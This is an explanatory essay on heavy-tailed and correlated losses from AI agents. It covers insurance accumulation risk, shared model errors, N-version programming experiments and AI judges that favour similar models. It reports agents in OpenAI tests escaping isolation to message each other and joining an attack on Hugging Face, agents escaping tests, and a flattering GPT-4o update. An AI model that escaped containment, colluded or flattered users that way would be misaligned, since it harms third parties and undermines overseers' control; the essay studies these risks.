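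The kind of limit also matters. Taleb and Cirillo distinguish a cap from a truncation, in which losses above the limit never happen and smaller ones take their place. Truncation at the same three points gives means of about 7, 28 and 100.

If the harm from an error has some limit, expected harm is finite, and the misjudgment comes from the estimate. Without a limit, expected harm could not guide decisions. An agent that errs once in a million decisions would have the same infinite expected harm as one that errs every time, so expected harm could not justify spending a dollar to make an agent more reliable.

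Spreading risk can also make a very large loss more likely. Someone who takes half of each of two independent risks, instead of the whole of one, normally lowers the chance of such a loss. With a tail exponent of 2, the chance falls by half. With an exponent of 0.74, it rises by about 20%, because there are now two chances of a disaster so large that even half of it is ruinous. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) cites a proof that spreading always increases the risk when the losses are independent, identically distributed and Pareto with an infinite mean. Trout and colleagues give the same warning to insurers of AI agents, who also face the risk of many claims arriving at once. Spreading helps again if losses are capped at a low enough level.

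### What is known about losses from AI

Nobody has a good estimate of the tail exponent for AI losses. Public incident databases contain mostly minor events and record severity too coarsely to fit a tail.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the MIT AI Incident Tracker as it stood in June 2026, when it held 1,498 incidents, with the severity of each kind of harm rated from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and ten had a rating of 5. The ratings rank harms but do not measure how far apart they are, so Giudici and colleagues avoid treating them as amounts. Whether the ten worst incidents outweigh the 1,166 mild ones depends on that missing information. They do if an incident rated 5 costs on average more than about 117 times as much as one rated 1, but if the ratio is 20, their total cost is only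 about 17% of that of the mild incidents. And since 5 is the top of the scale, a loss of $10 million and a loss of $10 billion could receive the same rating.

The databases are also a biased sample. Abraham, Chen and colleagues point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) that the AI Incident Database depends on media reports, which under-represent minor events and over-represent prominent ones. This can make a tail look heavier than it is. If journalists are twice as likely to report a loss each time its size increases tenfold, the apparent tail exponent falls by 0.3, so a true exponent of 1.2, which implies a finite mean, would look like 0.9, which implies an infinite one. Companies that keep large failures quiet would make the tail look lighter.

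The amount of news coverage an incident gets does not measure its harm. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a dataset built from hundreds of millions of news records, groups reports of the same incident, so researchers can count them, but it gives severity only as a label. A power law in the report counts would describe how attention spreads. A strange chatbot reply may get more coverage than a billing error that costs a thousand times as much.

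For now, people infer the shape of the AI loss tail from neighbouring fields. The insurance study *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks its severity scale against known losses elsewhere, from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar failures of payment systems. It states that it does not use those records to estimate real claim rates for AI agents.

Losses in many related fields have heavy tails. In data on banks' operational losses, which come from failed processes, systems and people, Chen and Wang report exponents from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two significantly so. The same review gives exponents of 0.65 for the size of detected corporate frauds and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents, and reports that cost overruns in information technology projects can have exponents of 1 or less.

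Thefts from crypto-asset software are a closer match in one respect, because the software moves large sums without anyone's approval. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied 601 technical exploits that an emergency control might have stopped. Fewer than 50 of them account for about 80% of the $9.6 billion lost. A Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.1 would concentrate losses to about that degree, but so would other distributions. Elem and Talmon report a power law with an exponent of 1.33, but don't say whether this is the tail exponent, which would make the mean loss finite, or the density exponent, which would make it infinite. They also present a test result of p < 0.001 as support for the power law, although in the usual version of that test such a low value is evidence against one.

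These comparisons make it reasonable to plan for a heavy tail in AI losses, especially for agents with broad access to money or computer systems, but they don't provide a value for the tail's exponent. An agent that can only issue small refunds has a different tail from one that can run commands on a bank's servers, even if both use the same model.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

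Heavy tails can still be a problem when money is finite, if losses can be large enough to impoverish a society. The economist Martin Weitzman showed why in a 2009 article on catastrophic climate change. He found that, under certain assumptions, a society should give up an unlimited amount today to have a little more in a future that might be disastrous. He called this result the dismal theorem.

The argument has two parts. First, people have to learn the distribution of outcomes from a limited record. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, a planner who is unsure how wide the curve is must give extreme outcomes more probability, which gives the planner's distribution a heavy tail. Second, a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In a standard model, cutting consumption to a tenth makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. If each further tenfold fall in consumption is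 only ten times as rare, each adds more to the average value of an extra dollar than the one before, so the average has no limit even though consumption can't fall by more than 100%.

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would give up almost everything it owned to remove a tiny chance of ruin from any source, and no society does this. The infinity disappears if there is a limit to how bad things can get, or to how much the worst outcome counts.

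Weitzman had accepted that a floor on consumption makes the answer finite, but he thought the result would then depend heavily on which floor was chosen. A simple example supports him. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe in which consumption has a 10% chance of falling below a tenth of today's level, a 1% chance of falling below a hundredth, and so on. With a floor at 1% of today's consumption, an extra dollar in the future is worth on average 1.2 times what it is worth today. With a floor at 0.01% it is worth 21 times as much, and with a floor at 0.0001% about 2,000 times. Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from an extreme assumption, but even without that assumption, how much to spend depends on a floor that nobody can measure.

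The exchange matters for proposals to weigh the benefits of advanced AI against a small chance of a global catastrophe, where a finite expected value may depend more on the floor an analyst chose than on the evidence. It has little bearing on a refund agent, whose errors cannot bring a society close to zero consumption even in its worst month.

### Limiting the size of a loss

For everyday uses of AI, a company can often set its own limit on how much harm a system can do. Software can refuse any refund above $50, and an agent can be denied permission to delete a database. Giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires is known as least privilege, and Trout and colleagues expect insurers to need minimum standards for it.

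A cap on losses lowers the mean and makes it possible to estimate. With an exponent of 0.74 and a record of 500 errors, the average loss in the record will usually be within about 20% of the true mean if no loss can exceed 100 times the minimum. If the cap is a million times the minimum, the standard error is about two and a half times the mean, so the average is almost useless as an estimate. A tight cap can therefore make the product model work reasonably well on a task where it would otherwise be useless.

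The cap has to apply to the total as well as to each action. A limit of $50 per refund still allows a loss of $500,000 if a bad update makes the agent get 10,000 decisions wrong. Taleb and Cirillo note the same problem in reinsurance, where each contract has a maximum payout but a company may hold many contracts on the same source of risk. A daily budget, enforced by software the agent cannot change, would mostly solve this problem.

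Stopping a loss after it has begun is less dependable than preventing it. In 52 well-documented interventions in crypto-asset systems, Elem and Talmon found that small groups of keyholders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident, while decisions by vote took days or weeks. Some thefts are over in a single transaction. After one exploit in November 2025, the operators of the Sonic network froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds were lost because the attacker could still approve transfers from a different address. In the same episode, the developers of the trading system Balancer could pause its newer asset pools but not some older ones, because the power to pause those had expired. A spending limit avoids the delay by blocking the transaction before any money moves.

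Limits also have drawbacks. A shop that caps refunds at $50 must pay people to handle larger ones or leave those customers waiting. Limiting what a company pays also doesn't limit the harm. Henderson and colleagues write that the data breaches at Marriott and Capital One probably exhausted insurance cover of $350 million and $400 million. Those caps limited what the insurers paid, and any loss above them fell on someone else.

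## Many copies failing at once

An agent that handles 10,000 refund requests is one model running 10,000 times, so whatever misleads it once can mislead it again.

### How correlation widens the spread

Let p be the chance that any one decision is wrong, and r the correlation between any two errors. The correlation is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the decisions are always right or wrong together. If one decision is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong is p + r(1 − p). With p = 1% and r = 0.1, this is about 11%.

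variance of the number of errors = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

The formula sums the variances and covariances of the N decisions. The variances, p(1 − p) each, add up to Np(1 − p). Each pair of decisions also adds its covariance, r × p(1 − p), twice, once for each order. With 10,000 decisions there are almost 100 million ordered pairs, so even when the correlation is small, the covariances outweigh the variances.

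If N is 10,000 and p is 1%, the shop expects 100 errors whatever r is. The standard deviation is about 10 when r is 0, but about 315 when r is 0.1. Agent B, which gets everything wrong in one month out of 100, has an r of 1 and a standard deviation of about 995.

Correlated errors don't average out over more decisions. If errors are independent, the share of wrong decisions gets closer to 1% as N grows, but with r = 0.1 the standard deviation of that share never falls below about 3 percentage points. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for expected shortfall, the average loss in a given worst fraction of outcomes. In its worst 1% of months, agent B costs the shop $20 per decision, whether it makes 10,000 decisions or a million. For agent A, whose errors are independent, the figure is about 25 cents at 10,000 decisions and 21 cents at a million.

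The correlation doesn't show how bad the worst month could be. An r of 0.1 can come from a fault that appears about one month in 11 and makes 11% of decisions wrong. It can also come from a steady 0.9% of errors plus a fault that appears one month in 1,000 and makes every decision wrong. Both give 100 expected errors a month and the same standard deviation, but only the second can ruin a shop that could survive 2,000 wrong refunds but not 10,000. The second fault is also much harder to notice, because ten years of monthly records would have an 89% chance of missing it, and the errors in them would then look independent.

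### Harm that grows faster than the number of errors

If every error costs $20, expected harm is $2,000 a month in all of these cases. That changes when errors make each other worse. Suppose a month with k errors costs the shop $0.20 × k². A month with 100 errors still costs $2,000, but 200 errors cost $8,000 and 10,000 errors cost $20 million. The mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so expected harm now depends on the correlation:

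| Correlation r | Standard deviation of errors | Expected harm at $20 per error | Expected harm at $0.20 × k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $2,000 | $2,020 |
| 0.01 | 100 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 0.1 | 315 | $2,000 | $21,800 |
| 1 | 995 | $2,000 | $200,000 |

The error rate is 1% in every row, but expected harm is about 11 times larger at r = 0.1 than with independent errors, and 99 times larger if all copies fail together.

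The square is a convenient assumption, and real costs may follow a different curve. Suppose staff can correct 300 wrong refunds a month at $20 each, and each one beyond that costs $200 because the customer leaves or sues. With independent errors, the shop never gets near 300 and expects to lose $2,000 a month. The fault that strikes one month in 11 raises the expected loss to about $15,000, while the one that strikes one month in 1,000 raises it to about $3,800, although r is 0.1 for both.

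Running out of repair capacity in this way was expensive in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and its chief executive put the loss at half a billion dollars in five days, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. That is $12,500 per server, far more than it normally costs to restart one. Delta had enough crew members, but the system that matched them to flights took the longest to recover. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, one of the crew-tracking tools could not process so many changes at once.

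Robotaxis ran into a similar limit during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before going ahead. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the blackout, and that requests for confirmation came in faster than the company could answer them. The delays added to the congestion, and Stanford CIS noted that some stopped robotaxis blocked others. Asking for confirmation is sensible for one car and takes only a few seconds, so an estimate based on single requests would have put the harm close to zero.

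Simultaneous failures also do more damage when customers have no alternative. Southwest and Alaska Airlines did not use CrowdStrike and had relatively few cancellations, according to KQED, so some stranded passengers could still book another flight. Trout and colleagues write that most companies that build on AI models keep a backup from a second provider, but a provider that can take on one business may not have capacity for thousands switching to it in the same hour. The backup may also fail on the same cases as the original model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies.

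The third reason is that failures can spread. In the 2008 financial crisis, falling prices forced banks to sell assets, and the sales pushed prices down further. Trading agents that share a model could do the same if they all sold on the same false signal. Nagaraj and Lee show that whether a failure spreads widely depends on a threshold. If each failed agent causes half a further failure on average, one initial failure leads to about two in total. At 0.9 the total is about ten, and above 1 the failure can spread through much of the network. Trout and colleagues sketch a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage that costs the United States several trillion dollars in output over five years, partly because insurers and investors withdraw. They offer it as a worst case, and nobody has data to check the ratio of lost output to direct damage.

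### What makes copies fail together

All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers usually add some randomness to its answers, but this doesn't make the copies' errors independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small language model answer the same two-choice questions, and the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. In a separate test, raising the randomness setting from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54.

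Those figures can't go directly into the variance formula for the refund agent. The copies in the experiment all answered the same questions, from a test built around popular misconceptions, whereas every refund request is different. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that measured agreement depends on the choice of models and questions, and on how one expects independent models to behave. If some questions are harder than others, even unrelated models will tend to fail on the same ones. For refunds, r is probably small in an ordinary month and rises sharply when many requests have something in common, such as a product recall that the shop's policy doesn't cover.

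Shared weights also attract attackers. A message that fools one copy will probably fool the others, so, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, an attacker can gain more as the number of copies grows, while the effort of finding the message stays the same.

Updates are another common cause. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), part of its software expected 21 pieces of data but received only 20. This did no harm as long as the detection rules ignored the 21st, as did all the rules used in testing and the first four sets sent to customers. On July 19, the company sent a rule that used the missing piece, and computers crashed trying to read it. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released its software in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it did not release detection rules in stages.

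An update can cause trouble without containing a bug. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, and reversed the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Trout and colleagues use the case to show how one company's choice can change the behaviour of every application built on its model.

Agents that run on different models can still fail together if they use the same tools. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw that could have exposed customer data through every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. They also note that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing the agent economy runs on, so two shops whose agents use different models could lose a day's sales to the same outage.

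Finally, agents can influence one another. In July 2026 OpenAI ran security tests with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly took part.

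Some of this shared misbehavior could have happened without any messages, because the agents ran on only a few models and many had received impossible tasks. But after one agent posted a discovery, hundreds dropped other work to build on it, and the investigators think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. Communication therefore seems to have raised both the number of simultaneous errors and the harm they could do. A test that runs one agent at a time can't measure either effect. The 90% applies only to agents that had already found the board, and the 700 agents were at most a few percent of those OpenAI launched.

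Trout and colleagues doubt that more than fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures among interacting agents. The evidence so far is mostly experiments and a few incidents, and nobody can say how often communication between agents turns one agent's error into hundreds.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Sharing a model can make results worse even if nothing malfunctions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with two hypothetical firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

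If two firms rank candidates with the same algorithm and it wrongly puts the best one last, both miss that person, whereas with separate evaluators the second firm may notice someone the first overlooked. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither used it. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm choosing second does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate, because the competitor then leaves better candidates behind.

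Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The firms' own evaluators put the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under a standard model of ranking errors, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, a firm's average hire is worth:

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
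|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

The algorithm is better in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up with 61.8 instead of 62.1. A firm that tested the algorithm alone would correctly find that it makes fewer mistakes but would not learn that sharing it costs both firms money.

The loss in this example is only half a percent, and if the algorithm is slightly better, at 62% accuracy, both firms gain by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem shows that shared errors can outweigh better accuracy, but not that they usually will.

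Measuring total welfare can also miss what happens to individuals. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, one good applicant in 100,000 gets five rejections. If all five use the same model, one in ten does. The number of wrong rejections is the same, but when the lenders share a model, a good applicant rejected by one can't get a loan from any of the others.

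*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when lenders can train on the same data without all rejecting the same person. If the errors come from random choices made during training, training several models separately can make unanimous rejections much less likely. If the data leaves out a small group of good applicants, all the models may reject its members however many times the lenders retrain, and only more data will help.

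### How insurers respond

Insurance works best when claims are independent, because the premiums of customers who have a good year pay for those who have a bad one. Insurers call the danger of many claims from one cause "accumulation risk". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which can turn what would have been one defective product into thousands of identical claims.

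Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $1,000 per shop whether the losses are independent or not. Now suppose the insurer wants enough money to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200:

| | Independent losses | All shops fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Money needed for 199 years out of 200 | $1.9 million | $100 million |
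| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $0.9 million | $99 million |
| Premium per shop if capital costs 10% a year | $1,090 | $10,900 |

The shared fault makes insurance ten times as expensive without changing the expected loss. Few shops would pay $10,900 a year to insure against an expected loss of $1,000.

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. A fault in one of these models could therefore cause losses for many of an insurer's customers at once. Trout and colleagues also report that, in March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI. An insurer with many such policies may not know how many of its customers depend on the same model.

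For now, insurers mostly limit what they will pay. According to Trout and colleagues, they cap cover at tens of millions of dollars and exclude some losses, such as those from a large outage at a model provider. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most general liability insurers build on, introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that cyber insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are also reviewing their wording after incidents in which agents escaped from tests. It is unclear whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker under existing definitions.

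A narrow exclusion for provider failures removes the losses that insurers find hardest to pool and keeps cover for ordinary errors. A broad exclusion also removes many independent errors that insurers could cover cheaply. Either way, the excluded losses stay with the businesses, which are usually less able to absorb a disaster than an insurer. Narrow exclusions are also hard to enforce because, as Trout and colleagues point out, an insurer needs good logs to prove that a loss began with the model provider.

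### Fixing a fault once

A shared fault is easier to fix because a company can find it once and correct it everywhere. If 10,000 clerks each misunderstood the refund policy in their own way, the shop would have to retrain them one by one. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo planned a single update for its whole fleet, Smart Cities Dive reported. Simultaneous errors are also easier to notice than scattered ones and may take less work to repair. If one script can reverse all 10,000 wrong refunds, harm grows more slowly than the number of errors, so correlation lowers expected harm.

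Trout and colleagues think insurers undervalue how fast AI systems change. Providers have quickly patched flaws that researchers found in their models, and developers rebuild much of the surrounding technology every few months, so claims from a hidden fault have less time to build up than claims from a toxic chemical.

A fix doesn't always undo the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Those that had already crashed still needed repair, and it took until July 29, ten days later, for about 99% of the affected software to be back online.

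Releasing an update gradually is safer than sending it to everyone at once. CrowdStrike now sends new detection rules to a small group of machines first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. If it had started with 1% of the machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The refund shop could do the same with the update that makes agent B get everything wrong. If 1% of requests went to the new version, it would handle about ten in the first three days. The shop would easily notice that all ten refunds were wrong, and it would lose $200 instead of $200,000.

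Small faults are much harder to catch with a staged release. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 2%, the shop would have to check about 1,000 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Staged release also misses faults that wait for a trigger. Waymo could have tested its software on a few cars for months without learning what would happen when hundreds of cars met dark traffic signals on the same day. A security fix that goes out slowly also leaves most copies exposed in the meantime.

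A company can also split the work between two different agents. Suppose each handles half the refunds and, like agent B, gets everything wrong in one month out of 100. The shop would have a bad month about twice as often, but usually with 5,000 errors instead of 10,000. If every error costs $20, expected harm would stay at $2,000. If harm grows with the square of the number of errors, expected harm would fall from $200,000 to about $101,000. It would still be only about $127,000 if the second agent had bad months one and a half times as often as the first. These figures assume that the two agents' bad months are independent, which may not be true if their developers trained them on similar data.

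## Checks that miss the same errors

The shop could have one agent check the other's decisions instead of splitting the refunds between them. Suppose the first agent gets 1% of decisions wrong and the checker misses 5% of errors. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.05%, or five unnoticed errors a month out of 10,000 decisions. But if the checker misses 60% of the errors the first agent actually makes, 0.6% of decisions are wrong and get through, which is 60 a month, or twelve times as many.

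The exact formula is:

chance of an unnoticed error = chance that the author errs × chance that the checker misses an error this author has made

A figure like 5% is usually measured on other errors, perhaps ones that staff planted in old decisions to test the checker. Using it here assumes that the checker finds this author's errors as reliably as it finds anyone else's.

Correlation does more damage between an author and a checker than between separate decisions, where it leaves the expected number of errors unchanged. An error gets through only if the author makes it and the checker misses it, and correlation makes these failures coincide more often than multiplying their rates would predict. Extra checkers widen the gap. If three checkers each miss 5% of errors and fail independently, one error in 8,000 gets past all of them. But if they all run on the same model, most of the errors that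 get past the first may get past the other two as well.

### Some cases are hard for everyone

A checker can miss 5% of errors on average and 60% of the author's errors if both have trouble with the same requests. Suppose 5% of requests are hard:

| | Hard requests | Other requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Author's error rate | 20% | 0% | 1% |
| Checker's miss rate | 60% | 2.1% | 5% |
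| Decisions that are wrong and get through | 12% | 0% | 0.6% |

A test with planted errors spread evenly over all requests would correctly measure a 5% miss rate. But the author errs only on the hard requests, where the checker performs worst, so the checker misses more than 5% of the author's real errors. The two agents can have trouble with the same requests even if they have different developers.

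*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), written for NASA, works out the general case. It studies N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that versions written separately would rarely fail on the same input.

Eckhardt and Lee define the difficulty of an input as the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If an input has difficulty d, two programmers chosen at random both fail on it with probability d². Averaging over all inputs gives:

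chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so separately written programs tend to fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If both conditions are equally common, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

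The effect is much larger when failures are rare. In one of their invented examples, about 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. The average failure rate is 0.02%, but two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote that fails less than once in a billion inputs would therefore need 17 programs instead of five.

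Voting can even increase errors on the hardest inputs. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a majority of three gets it wrong about 65% of the time, and a larger panel does worse.

The formula assumes that both programs come from the same population of programmers. But an author and a checker may have trouble with different things, and then the covariance between the author's error rate and the checker's miss rate replaces the variance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives this version of the formula for AI systems that build and test software. In the table, the covariance is 0.55 percentage points, which is the whole difference between 0.05% and 0.6%. The covariance can also be negative, if the checker is best where the author is worst. Two checks can therefore do better than independent ones would, but only if someone chooses them to have different weaknesses.

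### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that reads simulated radar data, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared 241 outputs per test with those of a reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

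Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. When checking whether three points lie on a line, others considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

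Knight and Leveson thought the shared errors came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not from the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. Their result showed that an N-version system may be less reliable than one would calculate by assuming that its versions fail independently, but they denied that it showed N-version programming to be useless. They advised against relying on the method where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

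### The same experiment with coding agents

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models between them and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Most of the others produced no usable program, and four gave wrong answers.

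On the million main tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The excess looks smaller than in 1986 partly because one program failed 10,469 times, which raises the expected number. The Pascal programs alone had 419 shared failures, where independence would give about three. The Python and Rust programs also had 419 each.

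The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests, and that two others shared failures on ten more. The 18 programs came from different agents and included all three languages, so changing the language or the agent did not remove the shared error.

Its main source was a pair of conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side also contains them, so these programs sometimes reported that the points did not fit when they did. Two other conditions were ambiguous because the specification left open which of two equivalent ways of measuring an angle to use, and the required rounding made them give different answers in very close cases.

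Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. But their evidence points more towards the difficulty of the problem, since many programs got the circle conditions wrong even though these have a clear right answer. A clearer specification fixes an ambiguity for every version at once, but it may not help a programmer or a model that uses the wrong geometry.

The same study makes a good case for redundancy. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote on every test:

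| Failures in a million tests | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting cut the mean by two thirds and removed the worst outcomes, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the mean for a group of three would have been about 0.3 instead of 131.

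Much of the improvement comes from the one very bad program, which accounts for more than half of the mean of 387. It failed on the 419 shared tests too, but it failed alone on about 10,050 others, where any two other programs outvoted it. Without it, voting reduces the mean by less than a third, from about 173 to about 123. A vote among three programs is very good at removing a mistake that only one of them makes, but it can't remove a mistake that two of them share.

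Using only programs written with OpenAI's Codex would have helped more than voting, since none of the 11 admitted ones failed on any of the million tests. But a company usually has to choose its programs before it knows which ones will fail. The experiment also covers only one problem, which has been in print since the 1980s, so some of the models may have been trained on it and on other people's mistakes in solving it.

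Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. A program counted as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Using five programs instead of three hardly changed the percentage.

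Using different models helped much more than using different languages. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. The programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a problem for the refund shop because its most expensive requests are also likely to be unusual. An ordinary test set with few such requests would make the author and checker look more independent than they are on those requests.

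### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Researchers have also measured shared errors outside programming, mostly with multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

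Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even two people who had never met would agree on a wrong answer more than a third of the time. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case good models will agree on right answers that are marked wrong. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

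The same pattern appears in Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement that their accuracy explains:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above the 82% expected, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that make different mistakes count as disagreeing.

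Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. These were open models from 2024 and earlier, and nobody knows whether the trend has continued at the same rate.

Even if it has, better models may let fewer errors through in total. Suppose an author and a checker each fail on 20% of cases, with a correlation of 0.3 between their failures. Both fail on 8.8% of cases. If a later pair each fail on only 5% of cases but with a correlation of 0.6, both fail on about 3.1%. Fewer errors get through, but the checker misses 62% of the author's errors instead of 44%. A company that knew only the 5% rate and treated the failures as independent would expect 0.25% to get through, about a twelfth of the true figure.

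Shared errors also affect AI judges, the models that companies use to grade other models' answers. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer will probably mark it right. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters graded answers without an answer key. It marked a much smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

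Goel and colleagues found that, across nine judges and 39 graded models, judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for the graded models' accuracy. They did not show that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its ability. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. Judges also underrate stronger models, because they can't give credit for right answers that they mark as wrong. A team that uses a judge to measure its agent's error rate may therefore underestimate that rate, and then multiply it by a miss rate that is also too low.

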